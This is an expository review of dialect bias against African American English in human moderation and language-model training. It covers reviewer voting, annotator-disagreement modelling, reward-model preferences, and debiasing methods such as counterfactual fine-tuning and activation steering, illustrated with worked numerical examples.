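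The effective number can also be high when reviewers share a bias, because correlation isn't affected by an error that is the same for every post. In the example above, the hundred reviewers rate every AAE post 0.8 too high, so on AAE posts alone their errors are uncorrelated and the effective number is the full hundred. If an equal number of standard posts is added, which the same reviewers rate fairly, r rises to about 0.14 and the effective number drops to about seven. A project leader who calculates the effective number for AAE posts alone therefore learns how precise the average rating is, but not whether it is accurate.

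### Taking a vote

Moderation usually ends in a yes or a no, so projects often use a majority vote. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags a harmless AAE post with probability 0.6, and reviewers' decisions are independent given the dialect. Once we know the post is in AAE, one reviewer's decision then doesn't help us predict another's. The table compares this with a probability of 0.4. Both probabilities are illustrations, not estimates from data.

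| Reviewers voting | Posts wrongly flagged if each errs with probability 0.6 | Posts wrongly flagged if each errs with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 101 | about 98% | about 2% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a bigger group is more likely to be right, and a very big one is almost certain to be. People usually cite the theorem in favour of voting, but if each voter is right less than half the time, a very big group is almost certain to be wrong.

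Going from three reviewers to five shows why adding reviewers does not cancel a shared bias. Two new votes can change the result only if the first three split 2–1. If each reviewer is wrong 60% of the time, the first three split 2–1 for the right answer in 28.8% of cases, and the new votes reverse that result if both are wrong (36%). The first three split 2–1 for the wrong answer in 43.2% of cases, and the new votes correct it if both are right (16%). The two extra reviewers therefore change 10.4% of all verdicts from right to wrong and 6.9% from wrong to right, which raises the panel's error rate by about 3.5 points.

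The theorem requires an error rate below one half for each kind of post, not just on average. Suppose half of the harmless AAE posts contain something that outsiders often mistake for abuse, such as a word ending in "-ass", and each reviewer wrongly flags these with probability 0.7 and the rest with probability 0.1. The average reviewer is wrong 40% of the time, as in the right-hand column. But a majority vote of three reviewers is wrong 40.6% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 42.3% of the time. The rate climbs towards 50% as the panel grows, because a large panel wrongly flags almost all of the posts that outsiders often misread and almost none of the others.

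### Mixing community and outside reviewers

Replacing some outside reviewers with community reviewers changes the error rates that go into the vote. If outside reviewers still wrongly flag a post with probability 0.6 and a community reviewer does so with probability 0.1, a majority vote of two outsiders and one community reviewer wrongly flags it 40.8% of the time. This is the probability that both outsiders flag it (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) plus the probability that exactly one does and the community reviewer agrees (0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048).

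| Panel of three | Wrongly flagged if community reviewers err with probability 0.1 | Wrongly flagged if they err with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No community reviewers | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| One | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| Two | 11.8% | 55.0% |
| Three | 2.8% | 50.0% |

Including one good community reviewer improves the panel a lot, but two outsiders can still outvote her. The panel is wrong four times as often as she would be alone, when her error rate would be only 10%. Even a panel with two community reviewers does slightly worse than one of them working alone. A project that can afford only one good community reviewer should probably let her decide the dialect posts herself.

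The panels look equally diverse in both columns, but in the right-hand column the community reviewers share much of the prejudice, as dialect speakers sometimes do. There, the first community reviewer lowers the error rate by 4.8 points instead of 24, which is 80% less. With two, the improvement falls from 53 points to under 10.

These figures cover harmless posts only, so a project leader also needs the same calculation for posts that really are abusive.

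### Agreement between reviewers

Project leaders rarely know these error rates, so they tend to look at agreement among reviewers instead. Kappa measures only consistency, so it can't reveal a bias that the reviewers share.

A shared bias can raise kappa. Suppose two reviewers label 200 harmless posts, half in AAE and half in standard English. Each flags 95% of the AAE posts and 5% of the standard ones, choosing independently within each half. They agree on 90.5% of the posts, and since each flags half of the total, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore 0.81, which most people would call excellent. Within each half alone, kappa is zero, so the reviewers agree more often than chance predicts only because both treat the dialect as an offence.

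Calculating kappa separately for each dialect would expose this case, but not a case where both reviewers react to the same harmless words in the dialect.

### Weighting reviewers by reliability

A more ambitious approach gives some reviewers more weight than others. The classic method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and the reviewers' error rates together, without an answer key. A common version works like this:

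1. Take the majority label for each post as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each reviewer's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Work out new provisional answers, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This method is good at finding people who click at random, but it can also discount a reviewer who is right when most are wrong. Suppose two outside reviewers and one community reviewer label 100 harmless AAE posts. The outsiders flag the same 60 and pass the rest, while the community reviewer correctly passes all 100. The provisional answers mark those 60 posts as offensive, so the outsiders appear perfect and the community reviewer appears to have missed every offensive post. Because she passes posts whatever the provisional answer is, her labels appear to carry no information,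 and the estimates immediately settle on giving them no weight.

The method would instead give the community reviewer more weight if the outsiders made fewer mistakes, and made them on different posts, because the majority would then usually be right. The problem is that it assumes reviewers' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed, so it counts two outsiders with the same misunderstanding as two independent witnesses. On the language-model judges, Kohli tried both this method and a simpler weighting by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, the two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

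Newer work tries to choose better panels as well as better weights. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also estimates reliability from unlabelled answers, but it uses nine small language models that the researchers picked to fail in different ways. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts which model judges will be reliable and selects those for its jury. The jury does worse when even the top-ranked judges perform poorly, and for AAE the pool may contain no judge reliable enough to select.

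### Whether there is a right answer

All of these calculations assume that each post has a true label. That is reasonable for what a sentence means, but less so for whether it is offensive. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that people may have when they judge a language model's outputs:

| Role | Why the judgement counts | How to combine judgements |
|---|---|---|
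| Extension | The annotator applies the designers' own standards, and the designers may overrule them | One answer is usually enough, and disagreement is noise |
| Evidence | The annotator knows something about a fact, or about what a community thinks | A majority can suit facts; for a community's views, keep the split |
| Authority | The annotators represent the population and have a right to decide | Majority rule is the usual starting point but needs a moral argument |

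Condorcet's theorem supports majority voting only when people are giving evidence about a fact. If 60% of AAE speakers find a post harmless and 40% don't, the finding is the split itself, and reporting only "harmless" leaves out the 40% who disagreed.

Community reviewers can have a claim to take part both because they know what the dialect means and because moderation decisions affect them. An AAE speaker who looks down on AAE may give unreliable evidence about whether a writer sounds intelligent, but still has a claim to help decide which posts a platform should allow. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the appropriate reviewer role for each.

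### Keeping and modelling individual labels

A project can at least keep every reviewer's label instead of only the majority label. *VARIATIONIST* (Ramponi, Casula and Menini, 2024) presents a tool for exploring such data and tries it on a public collection of hate speech labels. A plural form of the n-word was less closely tied to the label "hateful" among Black annotators than among most other groups. Majority labels alone would have hidden this difference. Someone still has to decide whose view counts, and they can choose only among the groups recorded in the data. This collection recorded annotators' race but not their dialect, so it can't show how AAE speakers judged the same text.

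A project with individual labels can train a model to predict how each annotator would label a post. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this in *Dealing with Disagreements*, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 annotators had labelled each post for hate speech. Their network processes the text in shared layers and has a separate output for each annotator. It scored 59.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hate speech the model catches. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Training 18 separate models, one for each annotator, scored 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

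The study scored all three models by how well they predicted the majority label, and the network's final label came from a vote among its 18 outputs. Every annotator's view therefore counts equally, and a prejudice that most of them hold will still determine the result. The separate outputs help show where people are likely to disagree, so a platform could send those posts to a human moderator. But if all 18 annotators misread a phrase in the same way, the outputs will agree and the post will not be sent for review.

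### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person deploying a system choose whose views it follows. Its dataset has 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of about 17,000. The user fills the twelve seats of a jury by specifying characteristics such as race, gender and politics. The software picks matching annotators, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

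On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier's error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for white annotators (0.87). Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. The lower errors mean that it predicted people's ratings more accurately, not that the ratings were right.

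Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the original data and changed about 14% of the classifier's decisions. Most of the changes were to comments that people disagreed about, but the researchers didn't test whether the changes were improvements.

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. A moderator could use this to check whether a post would have stayed up with two more Black jurors. The data again recorded race but not dialect, so the moderator could not run the same check for two more AAE speakers.

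Jury learning assumes that the person who picks the jury has good intentions and knows whose view should count. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. Taking the median result protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but they note that it works less well against systematic errors that affect most or all jurors.

### Asking the targeted group

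The person choosing a jury may not recognise whom a comment is about, or may pick jurors who share their own opinions. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, therefore tried to automate the choice. One model predicts which group a comment might harm. Another predicts how members of that group would rate it, using their demographic details and their answers to a survey about life online. This cut the error in predicting the group's average rating by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59.

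In a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. On its own, whether someone thought toxic posts were a problem predicted their individual ratings about as well as any demographic detail did, with an error of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for race alone.

The method assumes that members of the targeted group are best placed to judge. This is sensible for insults, since they know and suffer the harm, though Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion. The assumption fits dialect bias less well, because the method identifies the people a text is about, and the person at risk is the writer. "I saw his ass yesterday" isn't about any demographic group, so under this method there is no reason to consult AAE speakers.

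### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that sends each text through different parts depending on the annotator's demographics. The paper compares it with jury learning and other methods on five data sets. On the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had used, the network predicted the ratings of every demographic group better than the other methods did. It did worse on a set of safety ratings that demographics barely predicted.

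The design assumes that people with similar demographics judge alike. That is doubtful for AAE posts, at least for race, because *Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference between Black and white raters but did find differences linked to raters' conservatism.

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group annotators who tend to give the same labels, without using demographic data. They tested this on 40 data sets in 18 languages, most of them African. On hate speech, their best version had an average F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. For sentiment (whether a text is positive, negative or neutral), the figures were 55.1 and 42.7.

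Some of that improvement probably arose because some majority-vote models failed to learn. In Nigerian Pidgin, 55% of the sentiment labels are negative, so a model that called every text negative would score about 24, and the majority-vote model scored 23.5. The scores for Mozambican Portuguese and Kinyarwanda also match what a model would get by always giving the most common label. A better-trained baseline might have narrowed the gap considerably.

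Each group of annotators gets one vote, regardless of its size. For Nigerian Pidgin, the eleven annotators formed groups of three, three and five. Voting by group gives a small group with its own view more influence than one vote per person would, but two other groups can outvote it, and the study still scored the results against majority labels. The software also cannot distinguish agreement based on knowledge of the dialect from agreement based on a shared dislike of it.

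A cheaper option is to simulate the missing reviewers. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two small language models descriptions of 1,000 invented people and had the models label posts from *Annotators with Attitudes*. Adding the word "black" to a description barely changed the ratings of AAE posts. One model's ratings averaged 3.39 out of 5 for Black personas and 3.43 for conservative ones, although the gap was much larger for some posts with a reclaimed n-word. Majority votes by crowds of up to 100 personas didn't move closer to the human labels as the crowds grew. When the researchers ran the same model repeatedly without personas, the majority vote slowly moved further from the human labels.

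## What reviewers' judgements change in a trained model

Most people whom a language system misjudges are judged by a model trained on reviewers' labels, such as "offensive", or on their choices between two replies, rather than by the reviewers themselves. Training can turn a mild bias in these judgements into a strong one. It can also leave a strong bias already in the model untouched, because reviewers never judged anything that would have revealed it.

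### From labels to a classifier

A toxicity classifier gives each post a probability p of being toxic. During training, a program calculates a penalty for each post, which is −log p if the reviewer called the post toxic and −log(1 − p) if not. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. For a group of posts that get the same p, the total is lowest when p equals the share that reviewers called toxic. If outside reviewers flag 60% of the harmless posts that contain "his ass", the classifier learns to give such posts a probability of about 0.6.

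The platform then has to turn this probability into a decision, for example by removing every post that scores above 0.5. With that cutoff, if reviewers flagged 60% of these posts, the filter removes all of them. If they had flagged 40%, it would remove none.

Adding dialect speakers' labels therefore changes the classifier's decisions only when speakers supply a large enough share. If AAE speakers flag only 10% of the same posts and supply a share s of the labels, the classifier learns a probability of 0.6 − 0.5s. This drops below the cut-off once speakers supply more than 20% of the labels. For a phrase that outsiders flag 90% of the time, speakers would have to supply more than half.

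Real classifiers have to generalise across posts that differ, without being given the reviewers' reasons for their labels. When a reviewer correctly flags a threat containing "finna", the model may also learn to treat the word as a warning sign. It needs many correctly labelled harmless posts containing "finna" to learn otherwise.

### Labels from the targeted group

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on different people's labels and compared the results. This is the closest thing to a direct test of who should label, but the labelled posts are about social groups and are not written in a dialect, so the study bears only indirectly on dialect bias.

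The team took 2,520 posts from Toxigen, a collection of statements a language model wrote about minorities. The posts concerned eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. GPT-4o wrote comments to go before and after each post, once to make the conversation harmful and once to make it harmless. After discarding poor conversations, the team had 6,822 posts, 4,302 of them with context.

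The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, supplied about 40,000 ratings. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group, from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders saw harm where members saw none more often than the reverse, except on posts about Asian people, where they more often missed harm that members saw.

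Existing moderation tools matched the members' labels poorly. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard were right 63.6% of the time on average, and Perspective alone was right 58.6% of the time. Only about 40% of the posts in the collection were toxic, so if the test posts had the same mix, a program that labelled every post non-toxic would have been right about 60% of the time.

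Suvarna and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 6,153 posts and tested it on the other 669.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against members' labels |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

The model trained on members' labels also beat the best existing system, OpenAI's o4-mini, by 5.5 percentage points. For posts about Black people, o4-mini scored higher, at 74.6% compared with the trained model's 71.8%, but the difference is only about two posts.

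The 5.5-point lead is weak evidence for community review, because one model had trained on members' labels and the other had not. In the table's fairer comparison, outsiders' labels alone account for 8.0 of the 10.9 points gained, and members' labels add the other 2.9, or about 19 test posts. If the models trained on outsiders' and members' labels classified 100 posts differently, a lead of 19 would mean a split of about 60 to 40, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The model trained on members' labels leads the one trained on mixed labels by two posts.

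The model trained on outsiders' labels agreed with members 72.3% of the time, almost the same as the 72.5% for human outsiders across the whole collection. The model trained on members' labels agreed with members slightly more often than human outsiders did. This is roughly what we'd expect if each model learned its own reviewers' point of view, although the close match between the first model and human outsiders may be a coincidence.

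The model trained on members' labels was also tested against members' labels, which gave it an advantage. That is defensible here because the question was how toxic a post would be to the group, which members are better placed to judge. But the test would have favoured members' labels even if the members had shared a mistake. Suvarna and colleagues also tested their model on three other data sets, including one based on Facebook's moderation rules, and its F1 scores were 1.7 to 4.1 points above the original model's. Those tests did not include the model trained on outsiders' labels, so the improvement may come from human labels in general.

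The difference could be larger for dialect, because outsiders could at least understand the posts in this study.

### From choices to a chatbot's replies

Choices between replies take a longer route into a model. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and developers usually fit the scores to reviewers' choices with this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the penalty's strength. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of reply A against reply B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the replies' scores, so a lower β makes the chatbot follow the scores more closely.

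Before training, a hypothetical chatbot is equally likely to give either of two replies that differ only in dialect. The table shows how often it would give the standard-dialect reply after training.

| Share of reviewers' choices for the standard reply | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99% |

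With a low β, the model follows even a weak reviewer preference in nearly every reply. Users who would have liked the other version rarely see it, even though the reviewers were divided. Real training follows this pattern less exactly, because reward models make mistakes and developers often stop early, but it shifts replies in the same direction.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so feedback can't teach a model to avoid a fault that both replies share. If both replies to an AAE speaker are condescending, reviewers can choose the less condescending one, but they can't ask for a reply as respectful as a speaker of standard English would have received. To do that, they would need to see the replies to both halves of a matched pair, which ordinary feedback doesn't show them. Hofmann and colleagues note that the common feedback data sets contain no examples that would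 train a model to treat speakers of AAE and standard English equally.

### Human feedback and covert prejudice

To test how human feedback affects covert prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They placed texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English in sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of each adjective on a list as the next word. For each adjective, they divided its probability after the AAE text by its probability after the standard text, took the logarithm and averaged the results. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. To test overt prejudice, they replaced the texts with the words "Black" and "white".

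Two measures summarise these associations. Favourability is the average rating of the five adjectives the model most strongly associates with the group, on a scale from −2 to 2 where "cruel" scores −1.81 and "brilliant" 1.86. Stereotype strength compares the adjectives that Americans most associated with Black people in a 1933 study with the rest of the list. It is positive if the model associates the group more strongly with the 1933 adjectives than with the others.

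| Measure | GPT-3, no feedback | GPT-3.5, with feedback | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, race named | 0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Favourability, AAE text | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
| Stereotype strength, AAE text | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |

Feedback clearly improved the model's output when a prompt named Black people, but neither covert measure changed significantly. Each figure is an average over only nine prompt wordings, so the comparison could have missed a real change. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% range for the change in covert stereotype strength, from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.09. Feedback therefore probably removed no more than about a sixth of that strength. The result for covert favourability is much less certain, with a range from a drop of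 0.3 to a gain of 0.55. A gain of 0.55 would be two-thirds of the overt improvement.

Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice. This comparison doesn't support that claim, since the small rise in covert prejudice was well within what chance could produce. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes did grow, because the overt ones improved.

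The finding rests on one pair of models that are now very old, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them besides the feedback. None of the later studies described here repeats the before-and-after comparison, but they do show that covert bias persists in newer models whose developers tried to remove offensive stereotypes. These include the 19 models Törnberg studied. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* adds Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. For nearly every trait it tested, these three models rated AAE tweets significantly worse than standard English versions of the same tweets, even when given each tweet separately.

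That study also reports more bias when the prompt named the dialect, at least when models compared two tweets directly, and presents this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues tested overt bias by naming a race and showing no text, while the newer study put a dialect label on a tweet that the model was rating. A model can produce flattering adjectives for "Black" and still give low marks to a tweet labelled as AAE. The newer study also tested only finished models, so it can't show whether feedback had reduced their overt bias.

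### How reward models score AAE

If general feedback carries a preference for standard English into chatbots, reward models should show the same preference. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. A model is right if it gives the better reply a higher score. The researchers left out the programming questions and used fixed rules to convert the rest to AAE.

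All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A model correctly ranked a refusal first for the standard English version, but when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it ranked a reply that supplied a PIN first. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, a different model ranked sympathetic advice first in standard English and a flat refusal first in AAE. An AAE speaker could therefore get a chatbot that is less safe and less helpful.

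The researchers also checked whether reward models give higher scores to replies in the same dialect as the prompt. All 17 scored a standard English reply above its AAE version, whether the prompt was in standard English or AAE. A chatbot trained on these scores would answer AAE in standard English, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in Fleisig and colleagues' study. Many AAE speakers want standard replies, so this isn't always a mistake, but the scores favour those replies regardless of what each speaker wants.

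These results are weaker evidence about the reviewers than they seem. The data sets used to train these reward models contain very little AAE, so most reviewers probably never had to choose between an AAE reply and a standard one. A reward model trained on so little AAE could do badly on it even if every reviewer was fair. Some of the preferences in RewardBench also don't come from people, because RewardBench assumes that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker model's. The test also depends on the better reply staying better after conversion.

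It is also unclear whether reward models penalize AAE written by people. When people had written both versions, only six of the 17 models scored the standard version higher on average, while nine scored the AAE version higher. A second test of the same texts, without prompts, gave slight evidence of a bias against AAE, as nine models tended to give lower scores to texts with more AAE-like vocabulary.

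Yang tested ten reward models by keeping the answer the same and changing only the dialect of the question. Eight showed a significant difference in scores, but not always in the same direction. On average, they gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in AAE. These differences were all small. One reward model built on Llama 8B scored answers to the standard version an average of 0.41 points higher before instruction tuning, but scored answers to the AAE version 0.19 points higher afterwards.

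The two studies are compatible. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models prefer standard English in replies, while Yang found no consistent preference about the questions. A reward model's scores could reasonably depend on how a reply is worded but not on how a question is worded. Neither team trained a chatbot with the reward models it tested, so it is still unknown how much these preferences affect users. However, *Rejected Dialects* cites a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, which found that training on preferences affected several global varieties of English unequally.

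### Bias from before the reviewers

Reviewers' choices adjust a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Yang examined nine base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet undergone instruction tuning or feedback. All nine predicted AAE versions of reasoning problems less well than the standard versions. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token (a word or part of a word), so the models typically gave the actual next token about 43% lower probability in AAE.

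Yang also calculated how each text would change the model if it were used for training. The changes from the two versions of a problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. The low similarity may mean only that the AAE wording was unfamiliar. The models were learning to predict the wording itself, so unfamiliar wording accounts for much of what they learn from a text. Randomly deleting 15% of the letters in a standard text had nearly the same effect, with a similarity of 0.36.

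Familiarity with African American English (AAE) alone wouldn't remove a model's bias against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE better but also showed stronger covert stereotypes about the people who speak it. The text from which a model learns AAE also includes mockery of the dialect.

Yang did no training experiments, so can't say how much of the final disadvantage arises at each stage. But if much of it comes from the original text, replacing biased reviewers with fair ones would only stop feedback from adding to the bias. The reviewers' judgements would have to address the existing bias directly to reduce it.

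### Removing bias without reviewers' labels

Developers can also try to remove the bias without asking anyone to judge AAE texts. One way is to train a model to give both halves of a matched pair the same score. The researchers behind *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,019 pairs of tweets:

1. Ask the model to rate the standard version of each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.
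2. Use those ratings as the correct answers for both the standard and the AAE version.
3. Train the model on most of the pairs, and test it on pairs it has not seen.

This method is called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning because it is based on how the model's output would change if only the dialect were different. It reduced the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated each tweet separately, and widened it for others. It was less reliable when the model was given both versions side by side, as it might be when ranking job applicants. Instructing the model to be fair reduced bias in most cases, sometimes by more than the training did, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

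A model trained this way inherits any mistakes in its ratings of the standard tweets. It also learns to equalise only the ratings that the researchers chose, so it could give two writers the same mark for intelligence and still recommend only one of them for a job.

Another approach changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied this to six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activations for 7,000 AAE texts and their standard English versions, and averaged the differences to find a direction from standard English towards AAE. Whenever a model ran, they shifted its activations slightly in that direction at the four layers that seemed to matter most.

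The main aim was to stop models from continuing African American English (AAE) text in standard English. Given an AAE text, the models originally chose an AAE continuation over a standard one 30% to 44% of the time. Steering raised this to between 50% and 66%, while ordinary fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect reached only 42% to 54%. Performance on standard English barely changed on most measures, although one model became noticeably worse at predicting it.

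Three AAE speakers then compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect 73.0% of the time and the original 9.8% of the time. They also rated the steered versions as exaggerated much less often than the originals. The speakers belonged to the research team, which is a weakness even though the test was blind.

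Steering also made the models more consistent across dialects when they labelled texts as positive, negative or neutral. One model gave the AAE and standard versions the same label 74% of the time before steering and 86% afterwards. But the study did not test whether steering changed what the models inferred about a speaker's intelligence or honesty, so a model could write better AAE and still rate AAE speakers as unfit for a job. Developers should also be careful about turning steering on for everyone, because many AAE speakers prefer a chatbot to use standard English.

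A third approach has models criticise each other's answers. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) compared this with two kinds of instruction. In the critique condition, one model wrote an answer, a second looked for stereotypes and unsupported assumptions, and a third revised the answer. The study used 15 matched pairs and eight tasks, such as suggesting a job for the writer or deciding whether to trust them. A language-model judge scored the bias of each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score for AAE minus the average for standard English.

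| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to be unbiased | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Told to reason step by step about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Critique and revision | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Critique produced the smallest gap in all three models, while both kinds of instruction made Llama's gap larger. With only 15 pairs and 120 answers per dialect in each condition, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance. Several pairs contain hardly any African American English. In one, both versions contain "Things ain't easy", and they differ only in using "doing" or "doin".

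Critique may work partly by making answers more cautious, since the bias scores for standard English fell as well. A model that declines to guess someone's job from one sentence treats everyone equally and is usually right to decline, but this caution doesn't help when the system has to choose between applicants. Ullasci and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also share the bias of the models it scores.

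### Rewarding a model for using dialect

Developers who want a chatbot to write in a dialect can replace reviewers' choices with a program that rewards dialect features. Painter, Srirag and colleagues did this in *DiaLLM* (2026) for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using three small open models. They trained a classifier to recognise 135 features of English dialects. The features relevant to the target dialect determined 80% of the reward, and the rest depended on whether the reply kept its meaning.

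Two of their training methods used this reward directly. A third, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The team made these pairs by converting existing standard English replies into the dialect by rule and marking the converted versions as preferred, so no reviewer chose between them.

Two native or near-native speakers of each variety compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. Training a model on one variety made its output recognisable as dialect. But the speakers did not give the highest ratings to the method that optimised most aggressively for the reward, and a separate linguistic analysis found that its output had the fewest recognisable dialect markers. A program that counts features can evidently give high scores to text that doesn't sound much like the dialect to its speakers.

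Automatic rewards therefore share a basic weakness with biased reviewers, because in both cases the model learns whatever earns a high score. The speakers gave their judgements only at the end, so these did not influence the training. Painter and colleagues call for better rewards, and speakers' choices between replies would be an obvious thing to include. Even a few of these choices might show where the feature count goes wrong.

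### Automatic methods compared with community review

None of these studies compares an automatic method with review by dialect speakers. Their results can't substitute for such a comparison because they measure different things: trait ratings, text continuations, a judge's bias scores, and how much a reply sounds like a dialect.

The automatic methods also depend on people more than their descriptions suggest. Crowdworkers wrote the standard English versions of the 2,019 tweets used for counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. If a worker took "She BIN married" to mean that she used to be married, the training would teach the model to treat two different statements as the same. For the steering study, a language model translated 17,479 tweets into standard English and back into AAE, and three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of these sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the meaning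 had been preserved.

For stereotyped judgements, asking dialect speakers to check matched pairs of sentences is probably safer than asking them to rate the writers. A speaker who privately thinks AAE sounds uneducated can still tell whether two sentences mean the same thing, and training then pushes the model to treat both sentences alike. The same speaker's ratings of how intelligent each writer seems could pass the prejudice on to the model.

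No study described here varies only the reviewers' dialect and then measures the model's dialect gap. ModelCitizens varied group membership, but its answer key came from one of the groups it was comparing. An experiment on dialect could train one model on each group's judgements and test both models on matched pairs. The right result would be no difference between the two versions in a pair, so neither group would have to supply the answers. The researchers would also have to check that both models still catch real abuse. The two groups of reviewers should be similar in race, age and politics, because differences in those could also cause differences between the models.

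The experiment would also need more test posts than ModelCitizens had. If the two models gave different verdicts on 15% of posts, the experiment would need about 1,300 posts, roughly twice as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy.

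## Reviewing after a machine has already judged

Once a system is in use, its reviewers mostly see cases it has already judged. A moderator looks at a post a program has flagged, and a recruiter looks at a list a program has ranked. Review corrects a wrong verdict only if the case reaches a reviewer and the reviewer overrides the machine. If either happens less often for dialect speakers, review can leave them further behind other speakers than they were before.

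The figures in this example are invented:

| | Dialect | Standard variety |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts the system wrongly flags | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged posts that reach a reviewer | 60 | 40 |
| Flags that reviewers overturn | 42 (70%) | 36 (90%) |
| Posts that stay wrongly flagged | 158 | 44 |

Reviewers corrected slightly more errors in the dialect posts than in the standard ones. But the ratio of wrongly flagged dialect posts to wrongly flagged standard posts rose from 2.5 before review to 3.6 after it. The platform could still truthfully say that review had narrowed the gap, because the difference between the groups fell from 120 posts to 114.

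The number of errors left depends on both steps:

errors left = errors made × (1 − share that reach a reviewer × share of those overturned)

This leaves 79% of the errors in dialect posts and 55% of those in standard posts. Better reviewers alone would not fix the problem. Even if they overturned all 60 dialect flags they saw, 140 dialect posts would stay flagged, 3.2 times the number of standard posts. Sending half of the flagged dialect posts to the existing reviewers would help more, lowering the ratio to 3.0. Treating both groups identically at both steps would only return it to 2.5, because removing the same share of errors from each group doesn't change the ratio.

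The example also leaves out abuse that the system fails to flag. Reviewers who see only flagged posts can't correct those errors at all.

### Which cases reach a person

Few organisations can afford to check every verdict, so developers often send reviewers only the cases the system is least certain about. This catches many ordinary mistakes but works badly for mistakes the system makes with confidence.

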